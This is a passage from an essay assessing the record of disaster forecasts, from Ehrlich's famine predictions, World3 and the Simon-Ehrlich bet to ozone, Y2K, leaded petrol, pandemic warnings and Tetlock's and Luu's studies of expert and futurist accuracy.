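In 2009 the Ehrlichs wrote that using scenarios had been the biggest tactical error in *The Population Bomb*, because critics treated them as failed predictions. Their complaint is fair, since the book calls the scenarios possibilities and says that none will come true exactly as written. But this defence doesn't apply to the opening page, which forecasts a specific event at a specific time with near-certainty. If "nothing can prevent" means a probability of 95%, the forecast's Brier score is 0.9025, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

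The Ehrlichs also argued that hunger had killed an estimated 200 to 300 million people since 1968, according to Wikipedia's article *The Population Bomb*. Most of these people would have died of long-term malnutrition and the diseases that come with it, which were already common when Ehrlich wrote. He had predicted that conditions would get much worse, but they improved. The world's annual death rate fell from 13 per thousand people in 1965–74 to 10 per thousand in 1985–90, according to the same article.

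The verdict on the famines Ehrlich forecast in 1968 should be "did not happen" rather than "averted", since he had also said that crash programmes would fail. In Publishers Weekly's *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich*, the interviewer said he had predicted crises unless birth rates fell. Ehrlich replied that the green revolution, as people call the spread of the new crops, had succeeded beyond his expectations. He was frank about why he was wrong, but he did not credit his book with preventing the famines. Borlaug had started breeding wheat in Mexico in the 1940s, and India bought 18,000 tonnes of his seed in 1966, two years before the book came out.

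Ehrlich never accepted that his basic argument was wrong. Population Connection (2026), a group he co-founded, quotes him as saying that humanity had only financed its population problem "with a credit card issued by the atmosphere". Modern farming does depend on fossil fuels, and the damage from their emissions may be very large. But this is a new forecast about climate, with no date, and it doesn't make the old forecast of famine correct. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), a polemic that likens Ehrlich to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, reports that at 90 Ehrlich still thought he had been wrong only about the dates. Trotsky's follower E. R. Frank had defended Trotsky in the same way. The polemic also quotes Brand's response, which was to ask how many years must pass without the world ending before the forecaster considers that his reason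 for predicting it was wrong.

### How *The Limits to Growth* works

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) made a more careful argument. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, officials and industrialists. Their computer model, World3, tracks quantities that build up or run down over time, such as people, factories, farmland, pollution and minerals in the ground.

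Feedback loops connect the stocks. Factories produce goods, some of which are used to build more factories. This reinforcing loop makes industry grow exponentially. Other loops slow growth, as when factories wear out or hunger raises the death rate. Some effects also arrive late. If couples began having only two children today, a young population would keep growing for decades, because so many people in it have yet to become parents. Such delays allow population and industry to grow past the level the planet can support before anything stops them. Modellers call this overshoot, and in World3 a collapse usually follows.

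The "standard run" assumes that people's values and the workings of the economy don't change much. It goes wrong in the following order:

1. Industry uses up the richest deposits, so each tonne of metal or fuel takes more machinery to extract.
2. Mining absorbs so much investment that the rest of industry can't replace its worn-out equipment, and output falls.
3. Farms lose the fertiliser, pesticides and fuel that they have come to depend on.
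4. Population keeps rising for a while because of the delays, then falls as people die for lack of food and medical care.

The team assumed that the world had enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, which it considered generous. But resources run out much sooner if use grows exponentially. If a resource would last *S* years at today's rate, and use grows by a share *g* each year, it lasts about ln(1 + *gS*)/*g* years. With 4% growth, a 250-year supply lasts 60 years, and a 500-year supply lasts only 76.

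When the team doubled the resources in the model, pollution caused the collapse instead. When they also added recycling and cut pollution per unit of output by three quarters, farmland ran out. When they also doubled crop yields, industry grew until pollution became deadly again. Replacing the higher yields with perfect birth control postponed the food crisis by only a decade or two.

Economists objected that these runs underestimate technology, because each improvement happens only once, by a factor of two or four, while population and industry keep compounding. If efficiency also improves by 4% a year, the supply in the example above lasts the full 250 years. World3 also has no markets in which rising prices prompt people to find substitutes. The book acknowledges that some of the model's inputs were guesses. For instance, the team assumed that ten times as much pollution would hardly shorten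 lives but that a hundred times as much would shorten them greatly.

### What it predicted, and for when

Many people remember *The Limits to Growth* as predicting that the world would collapse, or run out of oil, by 2000. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, notes that none of the book's scenarios has a collapse before the end of the twentieth century. The mistake probably comes from the book's table of how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing exponentially. It gives 20 years for oil and 21 for copper, but the next column gives 50 and 48 years if reserves proved five times larger. The table was part of an argument about exponential growth, and the book's standard run assumed resources much larger than known reserves.

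The team deliberately kept the dates on its graphs vague and wrote that the exact timing "is not meaningful". The newsletter *Limits to Growth Update* added dates to the standard run, putting the peak of food and industrial output per person in the 2020s and the peak of population about a decade from now. The book's firmest forecast is that growth in population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", unless there is a major change in the present system.

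The forecast runs until 2072, so it can't be judged yet. *Physical basis of sustainable development* (2016) called the model's predictions unrealistic and a limit around 2030 unreasonable, arguing that growth has depended more on technology than on the supply of particular resources. It may be right, but it was written 14 years before 2030. A bigger problem for scoring the forecast is that it applies only if there is no "major change", and the book doesn't say how large a change has to be. If growth continues past 2072, defenders could say that solar power or smaller families were the major change.

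Researchers have compared the model with data several times. Turner looked at the years from 1970 to 2000 and found that the world had followed the standard run most closely. Gaya Herrington extended the comparison in 2021 in *Update to limits to growth*, using a revised version of World3 and four scenarios. The data best fitted the scenario in which resources are twice as plentiful as in the standard run and pollution causes a collapse, and the one in which rapid technical progress leads to a milder decline. The fit was worst for the scenario in which society deliberately limits growth.

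These results are weaker evidence of a coming collapse than they seem. Herrington acknowledged that for several variables the scenarios separate clearly only after 2020. Before then, nearly all of them show population and industry growing, as would any forecast that extended the existing trend. The comparisons show that the model describes growth reasonably well, but its distinctive claim is about what follows that growth.

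More recent work comes closer to testing that claim. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues refitted the model to current data and again got overshoot and collapse, beginning this decade. In a blog article that hadn't been peer reviewed, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, Warm (2026) used the number of motor vehicles built each year as a stand-in for industrial output. According to *Limits to Growth Update*, his results suggest a later and more gradual decline than the model's standard run. But vehicle production is a poor measure of all industry. It has stagnated since 2017, but a pandemic, a shortage of computer chips and saturated markets can explain much of that, and world electricity use kept rising.

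*The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026), a preprint, argues that researchers have concentrated on the model's accuracy and paid too little attention to the value judgements built into its scenarios. This criticism matters for policy, but it doesn't help predict whether industrial output will fall.

### The Simon-Ehrlich bet

The economist Julian Simon thought that resources would become cheaper even as the population grew. When something is scarce, its price rises, which rewards people for finding more of it, using less or inventing a substitute. In 1980 he offered to bet on the future price of any raw material. Ehrlich accepted, together with the physicists John Harte and John Holdren, and they chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They bought, on paper, $200 worth of each. Simon would pay them the difference if the basket cost more in 1990 after inflation,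 and they would pay him if it cost less.

The world's population grew by 800 million during the decade, according to Marketplace (2025), yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Consumer prices had risen by nearly 60%, so the basket had to cost about $1,580 in 1990 to keep its value. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, which corresponds to the 36% real fall reported in Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon-Ehrlich Bet*.

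Simon would have lost the bet in most other ten-year periods since 1900, although his admirers often treat his win as proof that he was right about resources. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, ran the bet with the same five metals over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8%. The period of the actual bet was one of the 15 worst for his side. *Better lucky than good* (2022) likewise found that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he chose his basket carefully.

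But these 99 bets overlap, and one starting in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with one starting in 1951. The data contain only about ten separate decades, and in an earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite, Simon won five out of ten. The result also depends on the method. Human Progress' *Luck or Insight?* answers Kiel and colleagues with data up to 2019 and a different calculation. Human Progress, which takes Simon's side, prefers to measure prices in hours of work. This makes metals look cheaper over time, because wages have risen faster than consumer prices. The measure is useful for showing what people can afford, but it partly reflects how productive workers have become, so it is less useful for judging whether metals are getting scarcer.

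A ten-year bet is a weak test because many things besides scarcity affect metal prices. In 1985, for example, an international cartel that had been holding up the price of tin ran out of money, and the price crashed. Suppose Ehrlich's theory implied a 25% chance that the basket would get cheaper in a given decade, and Simon's implied 60%. Someone who started out thinking the two theories equally likely should have raised their probability for Simon's from 50% to 71% after the bet, which is still far from proof.

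The long-run trend is better evidence, and it favours Simon. Hannah Ritchie's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (Our World in Data, 2025) tracks the prices of the five metals back to 1900. According to Marketplace's summary of her findings, the prices have changed little over the past century, although the economy is vastly different. If growth were exhausting these metals, we would expect a lasting rise in their prices by now.

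Ehrlich and Simon never agreed on a second bet. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed betting on 15 trends, including global temperature and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy, rather than on the state of the environment. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak found in *Care to Wager Again?* that Ehrlich and Schneider would have come out ahead over the first decade on the trends that can be measured well enough. So Ehrlich could be right that the environment was getting worse in many ways and still be wrong that people would starve.

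### What population control cost

The fear of overpopulation did serious harm, although people sometimes defend mistaken warnings on the grounds that they only make everyone more careful. Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that the United States should have supported a proposal to sterilise all Indian men with three or more children. "Coercion? Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause," he added. He also praised William and Paul Paddock, who wanted to stop sending food to countries they considered beyond saving, including India. No government adopted the Paddocks' plan as a whole, but if the United States had cut off food aid to India, it might have caused the famine that Ehrlich predicted.

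India's government suspended civil liberties in 1975, and in the year from April 1976 it sterilised more than 8 million people. Officials with quotas to fill withheld wages, licences and ration cards from people who refused, and in some places the police rounded men up. An official inquiry later counted more than 1,700 deaths connected with the operations. China introduced its one-child policy in 1980 and kept it until 2015. In 1983, Chinese doctors performed about 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many of them under pressure from officials.

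Pessimists Archive blames both programmes on governments adopting Ehrlich's ideas. The geographer Danny Dorling, in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026), more cautiously says that Ehrlich's overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies. This seems closer to the truth, at least for India, which started its family planning programme in 1952, well before the book. The influence of computer models like World3 is easier to trace in China. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh found that Song Jian, a missile scientist who helped design the one-child policy, encountered European work of this kind at a conference in Helsinki in 1978. He then used similar methods to project that China's population could pass 4 billion within a century.

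Nobody can say how many of these operations would have taken place without the forecasts. The benefits were smaller than the governments had hoped. Chinese women had nearly six children on average in 1970 and fewer than three by 1979, before the one-child policy began, though earlier campaigns had also used pressure. Moss (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful*, lists China among the countries that now have extremely low birth rates and shrinking workforces. The Chinese government is now trying to persuade people to have more children.

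## Warnings that were acted on and warnings that were ignored

Most lists of failed prophecies include Ehrlich's famines but leave out disasters that people prevented after a warning and disasters that struck after people ignored one. Ozone loss, the year 2000 computer bug, leaded petrol and covid-19 may belong among these cases. They are as hand-picked as any list of failures, so they can't show how often warnings are right. But they do show what evidence is needed to say a disaster was averted, and how much harm a mistake in either direction can do.

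### The ozone layer

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A layer of it, mostly 15 to 35 kilometres up, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, who would later play down the danger from Kuwait's oil fires, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy part of this layer. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators and spray cans. The chemistry works as follows:

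1. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground and don't dissolve in rain, so they stay in the air for decades and slowly mix upwards.
2. High in the stratosphere, strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂).
4. The new molecule, chlorine monoxide, meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). The chlorine is then free to start again, and one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

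Committees of the US National Academy of Sciences predicted in 1979 that about 16% of the ozone would eventually be lost, but in 1984 they predicted a loss of only 2 to 4%. A sceptic could reasonably have thought the scare was fading. The next year, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, a hole nobody had forecast. Chemists found that reactions on ice clouds in the very cold polar air were releasing chlorine much faster than the models had assumed.

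In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments to this treaty, the Montreal Protocol, ended nearly all CFC production by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest. Chlorine in the stratosphere peaked in the late 1990s and has fallen since. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

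*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which production of CFCs and similar chemicals grew by 3% a year. The model calculates the atmosphere's chemistry, heating and winds together, because losing ozone cools the stratosphere, which changes the winds and causes further losses. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled during summer in the northern mid-latitudes.

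The figure for 2065 depends heavily on the assumed growth of 3% a year. At that rate, production in 2065 would be about ten times that of 1987, and people would probably have cut back long before then as skin cancer spread. *It's official*, a post on the geoscience blog all-geo, points out that the model also leaves out the warming of the sea that CFCs would have caused as strong greenhouse gases. The figure for 2020 is more believable because it assumes only 33 years of growth after the treaty. CHE (2013), a health and environment network, cites a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs prevents 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

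Even without the simulation, there is strong evidence that the treaty averted a disaster. Part of the damage happened before the treaty took effect, when the Antarctic ozone hole appeared as CFCs were building up. In 1987, measurements from a research aircraft flown into the hole showed that ozone dropped where chlorine monoxide rose, as the theory predicted. Ozone then stopped declining at about the time chlorine stopped rising. Few other predicted disasters have left such evidence, because people usually prevent either all of the damage or none of it.

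Richard Stolarski, who helped produce the simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it has, and called himself naive about the politics.

### The year 2000 bug

The evidence about the year 2000 bug is much weaker. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, traces the fault to the 1950s and 1960s, when computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits. They expected the machines to be replaced before this mattered. In 2000, a program working out the age of a customer born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65.

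People disagreed about what would follow. In June 1998 Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said he didn't know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. Almost any outcome would have fitted this statement. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 70%. He knew that repairs were under way, so he can't claim that they averted the recession he forecast. The world economy grew by more than 4% in 2000, so his forecast has a Brier score of 0.49.

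The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), puts American spending on the problem at about $100 billion, of which the federal government spent $8.5 billion. Estimates of worldwide spending ran from $320 billion to $500 billion. Even so, Medicare payments were late, credit card companies billed some customers twice, a spy satellite system worked badly for a time, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. Engineers fixed most of the faults quickly, and none caused serious disruption.

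The committee concluded that the effort had been justified. Sceptics point out that Italy, Spain and Russia spent much less per person than the United States and also had few problems. This is a good kind of argument because these countries, like the neighbouring island that kept the old variety of wheat, show what happens when people take fewer precautions.

The committee found the quiet abroad "somewhat surprising" and offered several explanations. Other countries used fewer computers. Those that started late could copy American tools and avoid American mistakes, and many set their clocks back or switched to manual operation. Other countries also did more than outsiders realised. About half of the 120 delegations at a United Nations meeting in December 1998 may not have known why they were there, but by the following June nearly every country had a serious programme. Some countries also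 hid their failures. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Bennett told the Senate that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their failures. The official international website listed no incidents in 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, although reliable news services had reported many there.

These explanations are plausible, but they suggest that a late, cheap effort would have been enough in many places. The committee had spent two years urging people to act, so it had a reason to conclude that acting had been right. Its own figures show that one important fear was mistaken. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors that control machinery, to fail. By the end of 1999, tests suggested a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

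Engineers could confirm that the Y2K danger to ordinary software was real by setting a system's clock forward and watching it fail. Much of the expected trouble with payrolls, bills and benefits can therefore fairly be called averted, while the mass failure of chips simply did not happen. Nobody knows how much of the $100 billion was spent on each problem.

### Leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley, the chemist who developed CFCs, had already created another global pollutant. At General Motors in 1921, he found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol prevented knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too early. In 1922 an American chemist, Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect on busy streets and pose a "serious menace to the public health". Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, quote Midgley's answer to the government. He said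 the company had considered the question very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", but was confident that the average street would be almost free of lead.

Workers who made the lead additive for petrol began to hallucinate insects, and some died in straitjackets. After five deaths at one New Jersey refinery in October 1924, New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol, according to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005). In May 1925 the Public Health Service held a conference on whether leaded petrol endangered the public as well as the workers.

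Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so "insidiously" that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, said that lead accumulates slowly and seldom produces striking symptoms. She asked the chemists to find a substitute for it.

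The other side had evidence too. Detroit's health department had interviewed 170 people who had handled the additive or the petrol for an average of more than 11 months, and found no illness that it could blame on either. Eleven cities in Ohio also reported no cases. But these surveys looked for obvious illness, mostly in adult workers, after little more than two years of sales, so they couldn't have detected the slow damage that Henderson predicted. He thought that not one good practising physician in a thousand would spot a mild case.

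In 1926 the Public Health Service found no immediate threat to the public, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead. Emissions peaked in the mid-1970s, when, according to Needleman and Gee, car exhausts in both the United States and Europe put some 200,000 tonnes of lead into the air each year. Researchers have since linked even low levels of lead in children's blood to lower intelligence, shorter attention spans and disruptive behaviour, and have found no safe level. The Nation estimates that about 68 million young American children had toxic exposures from petrol between 1927 and 1987. In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that lead, mostly from petrol, had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 each on average. Both figures are extrapolations from blood surveys, which barely existed before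 the 1970s, but children's blood lead fell quickly as lead came out of petrol, so there is little doubt that petrol was the main source.

Henderson gave no date or number, but he correctly predicted the event and the mechanism, including the slow response. The United States and Europe phased out leaded petrol 50 to 70 years after his warning. Kovarik reports that Henderson also told newspapers in 1924 that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause gas poisoning and mania among people along the street, but nothing like that happened.

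### A pandemic warning

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned of "a very real threat" from a fast-moving respiratory disease. It said such a pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy, and that the world was not prepared. Doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases of covid-19 about three months later.

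The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people died than normal in 2020 and 2021. World output shrank by about 3% in 2020, when forecasters had expected it to grow by about 3%. The board was therefore close on the economic damage but several times too high on deaths. However, its death toll described what a repeat of the 1918 influenza might do, and the board did not say the next pandemic would be that bad. It also gave no date or probability, so it deserves credit for naming the right kind of disaster but not for its timing.

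Governments could have done little in three months, but experts had been giving similar warnings for years. Many governments had written pandemic plans, mostly for influenza, so they only partly ignored these warnings. Even specialists misjudged who was ready. An index of health security published in October 2019 ranked the United States and Britain as the two best prepared countries, but both went on to have higher Covid-19 death rates than many other rich countries.

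Other pandemic warnings have not come true. David Nabarro, who coordinated the United Nations' response to bird flu, said in 2005 that a pandemic could kill between 5 and 150 million people. The virus he was worried about has still not caused one. Counting only the 2019 warning therefore makes pandemic experts look like better forecasters than they are.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

A fairer test would begin with a long list of cases and judge them all by the same rules. Hansen and Tickner attempted this for health and environmental regulation in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review that the European Environment Agency published in 2013. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had called a false alarm or overregulation. Most of the 88 cases came from four works by critics of health and environmental scares.

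They accepted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions. A government had to have acted against the suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label. There also had to be at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, in later evidence that the activity did not pose that risk. They relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national agencies, and finally on journal articles. Counting the verdicts in their list gives these totals:

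| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No government acted | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned saccharin, the safety of irradiated food for consumers, and southern corn leaf blight. Saccharin causes cancer in rats, but in a way that doesn't seem to apply to humans. The blight had destroyed much of the American maize crop in 1970, so officials had farmers plant extra in 1971. It returned but did less damage, probably because of the weather.

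Critics could count more false alarms. The claim that a vaccine causes autism was false and frightened many parents, but Hansen and Tickner exclude it because no government restricted the vaccine. Excluding it makes sense in a study of regulation, but less sense if the question is whether to believe warnings. Adding all eleven cases of this kind gives 15 false alarms, although at least one of the eleven, the Dalkon Shield contraceptive, did injure many women. Treating the 32 uncertain cases as false too gives 47, or 53% of the list.

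Some individual verdicts are also doubtful. Hansen and Tickner class the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators consider it safe at normal levels. A large 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, so that case now looks more like a false alarm. They also class the human form of mad cow disease as uncertain, even though it has killed more than 170 people in Britain. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

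The reviewers' sympathies may have influenced how they sorted the cases. The review belongs to a series that generally favours precaution, and another chapter, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, partly blames opposition to precaution on "vested interests". Still, nearly half of the cases the critics chose as examples of needless alarm don't qualify, even on the count most favourable to the critics.

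But the review can't show how often warnings are false, because its 88 cases are not a sample of all warnings. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers, but they did not count missed dangers in the same way.

### The cost of each error

Acting on a false warning wastes the cost of the precaution, and ignoring a true one lets the disaster happen. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*. If the chance of the disaster is *p*, the precaution is worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. A warning can therefore be worth acting on even if it is probably false.

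In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a swine flu virus similar to that of 1918, and one died. Officials noted that a new strain had never appeared without a major epidemic, but they had very few cases to go on. A popular theory held that epidemics came every eleven years, though that put the next one in 1979. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution".

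About 40 million Americans had the vaccine before reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, stopped the programme in December. By Hansen and Tickner's figures, the programme cost roughly $225 million, nearly half of it from lawsuits. The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented all of such a loss, the programme was worth its cost as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 3 to 6%, depending on which loss is used. If it could have prevented half, the chance had to be above 6 to 12%. So Ford's decision may have been sensible even though the epidemic never came.

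Officials could still have made the mistake less damaging. One adviser suggested producing the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The head of the government's disease control centre thought distributing the vaccine at that point would take too long, and the committee never properly discussed the idea.

| Case | Error | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | False alarm | About $225 million, and 107 reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome with six deaths by mid-December |
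| Year 2000 bug | Partly a false alarm | An unknown share of $100 billion in the United States |
| Leaded petrol | Missed alarm | Toxic exposure of about 68 million young American children |
| Covid-19 | Partly a missed alarm | An unknown share of about 15 million deaths in two years |

The missed alarms in this table did far more harm than the false ones, but partly because of which cases the table includes. The forced sterilisations in India and China show that acting on a mistaken forecast can also hurt millions of people. How much harm a false alarm does depends largely on the precaution taken. Alcohol could also stop engines from knocking, so motorists would have lost little by using it instead of lead, even if the warnings about lead had been wrong.

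All of these harms were limited. Covid-19 killed about 0.2% of humanity in its first two years, and governments could still take lead out of petrol after ignoring the danger for half a century. If people ignored a correct warning of extinction, nobody would be left to fix the mistake. The rule above is also hard to apply to extinction, because if *L* is large enough, almost any precaution seems worth taking, however unlikely the disaster.

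## What studies of forecasters have measured

Anyone deciding whether a precaution is worthwhile needs an estimate of how likely the danger is, and usually has to get it from someone else. Famous cases like Trotsky and Ehrlich can't show whose estimates to trust, but several researchers have tested forecasters they chose in advance.

### Tetlock's experts

In a test of forecasters, Philip Tetlock collected roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 experts between 1984 and 2003, according to PanAm Post's *Why Experts Almost Always Get It Wrong* (2019). The experts included officials, professors and journalists, and many of them commented or advised on politics and economics for a living.

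*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the 2005 book that reported the results, describes the questions. Each offered three outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely they seemed. For example, an expert might judge whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between.

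Tetlock found that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, which gave every outcome one chance in three. Experts did slightly worse than forecasts that simply extended recent trends, and much worse than formal statistical models. They did no better in their own fields than outside them. They easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, though summaries of the study seldom mention this.

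Overconfidence can make a knowledgeable person score no better than a chimp that gives every outcome the same probability. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an expert gives 80% to the one she thinks most likely and 10% to each of the others. She gets a better Brier score than the chimp only if her top choice comes true more than 57% of the time. If it comes true half the time, she is picking outcomes better than chance but still scores worse than the chimp. If she had given her top choice 50% and the others 25% each, she would have needed to be right only 42% of the time.

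The economist Bryan Caplan objects that the study was too hard on experts, because the questions were difficult and the three options already excluded absurd answers, such as growth of a million per cent, that a chimp picking at random might have chosen. This is a good defence against the comparison with the chimp, but it doesn't explain why experts did worse than the rule that trends continue, which was tested on the same questions.

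### Hedgehogs and foxes

Behind the averages, two kinds of expert performed very differently. Tetlock called them hedgehogs and foxes, names he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had quoted an ancient Greek poet's line that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog one big thing. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe hedgehogs as people who apply one favourite tool to many subjects and readily call things certain or impossible. Foxes draw on many sources and often say "maybe". Hedgehogs as a group did worse than random guessing, while foxes did better than it and sometimes beat forecasts that assumed trends would continue. Political ideology, qualifications and access to secret information made no such difference.

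Foxes learned more from their mistakes than hedgehogs did. Bayes' theorem specifies how much a surprising result should change someone's beliefs. After a failed forecast, foxes changed their minds by 59% of that amount and hedgehogs by 19%. If a failure should have cut an expert's confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, the typical fox would have dropped to 62% and the typical hedgehog only to 74%. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review written for investors, reports that hedgehogs moved much further after a forecast came true, by 80% of the prescribed amount.

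Experts who had been wrong often said they had the right idea but the wrong date, as E. R. Frank said of Trotsky and Ehrlich said of himself. Others said they had made "the right mistake", because it is safer to overestimate a danger than to underestimate it. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for this second defence, but the hedgehogs still did worse. The severity of a disaster can justify acting on a low probability, but it is not a reason to call the probability high.

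According to LeCompte, Tetlock also found that moderates forecast better than extremists, whether the scale ran from left to right or from optimist to pessimist. Extreme pessimists overestimated the chance of change for the worse, extreme optimists overestimated the chance of change for the better, and both lowered the hedgehogs' average. Extreme views did little harm to foxes' forecasts and may have improved them slightly. Experts in general overestimated the probability of change and of rare events.

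These results are a good reason to distrust someone who confidently predicts upheaval, but a weaker reason to dismiss someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 5%, because that is not a bold forecast in Tetlock's sense. Hedgehogs can also be useful in groups. The average of all their forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their mistakes partly cancelled out.

Trotsky fits the hedgehog type in most respects. He applied one theory everywhere and called many outcomes inevitable. He also predicted the fate of whole systems poorly, which matches LeCompte's description of hedgehog experts' long-term forecasts as notably weak. But he had some of a fox's habits too, such as writing down what would make him reconsider his theory.

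Trotsky's record can't confirm Tetlock's finding. Tetlock compared the averages of two overlapping groups, so one inaccurate hedgehog is unsurprising whether or not style of thinking affects accuracy. A fair comparison would need foxes who answered the same questions in 1939 and 1940. Tetlock also used a questionnaire about how his experts thought to sort them, whereas we know Trotsky's style from the same writings that contain his failed forecasts.

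### Luu's futurists

Tetlock's experts answered questions other people had written, but the futurists Dan Luu took from Wikipedia's list had chosen what to predict. Luu graded their predictions as written, so one that came true ten years late counted as wrong. He didn't grade statements that something "may" happen, because they can't be false. To avoid picking out only the bad predictions by the physicist Michio Kaku, he graded every scorable one from the start of a 1997 book until he gave up reading somewhere in the middle.

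| Forecaster | Share correct | What the forecaster relied on, according to Luu |
|---|---|---|
| **From Wikipedia's list** | | |
| Patrick Dixon | 10% | Extending current trends |
| Ray Kurzweil | 7% | Exponential progress in nearly everything |
| Michio Kaku | 3% | Great faith in quantum physics, computers and biotechnology |
| Jacque Fresco, Buckminster Fuller, Gerard O'Neill | Near 0%, from few predictions | Faith in science (Fresco), wordplay (Fuller), reversing earlier futurists' mistakes (O'Neill) |
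| John Naisbitt, Alvin Toffler | Mostly too vague to score | Counting newspaper stories (Naisbitt), exponential trends (Toffler) |
| **Added from memory** | | |
| Steve Yegge, a software engineer | 50% | Detailed knowledge of his industry |
| Bryan Caplan | 100% of 23 bets, by his own count | Betting against other people's rash claims |

Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right. If each of his claims is treated as a 95% forecast, like Trotsky's categorical claims, his Brier score is 0.84, worse than Trotsky's 0.60 on the strict reading. Most of his correct predictions were safe ones, such as that no giant economic collapse would stop growth.

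Other graders have judged Kurzweil less harshly. Holden Karnofsky, who worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy, called his record something between "mediocre" and "fine", based on volunteers' ratings of his predictions for 2009 and 2019. Luu re-examined the 2019 ratings and found that only 3 of the 105 predictions had an average that rounds to "true". They disagree partly about what a forecast is for. A prediction that comes true ten years late can show that the forecaster understood where technology was heading, but anyone who had planned around the date would have lost money.

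The futurists Luu found inaccurate relied on one or two big ideas, knew their subjects superficially and seldom examined their past mistakes. Dixon, for example, saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have a great many by 2005, although he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly. The accurate forecasters knew their subjects in detail and judged themselves harshly. Yegge, for instance, thought readers had scored him too generously.

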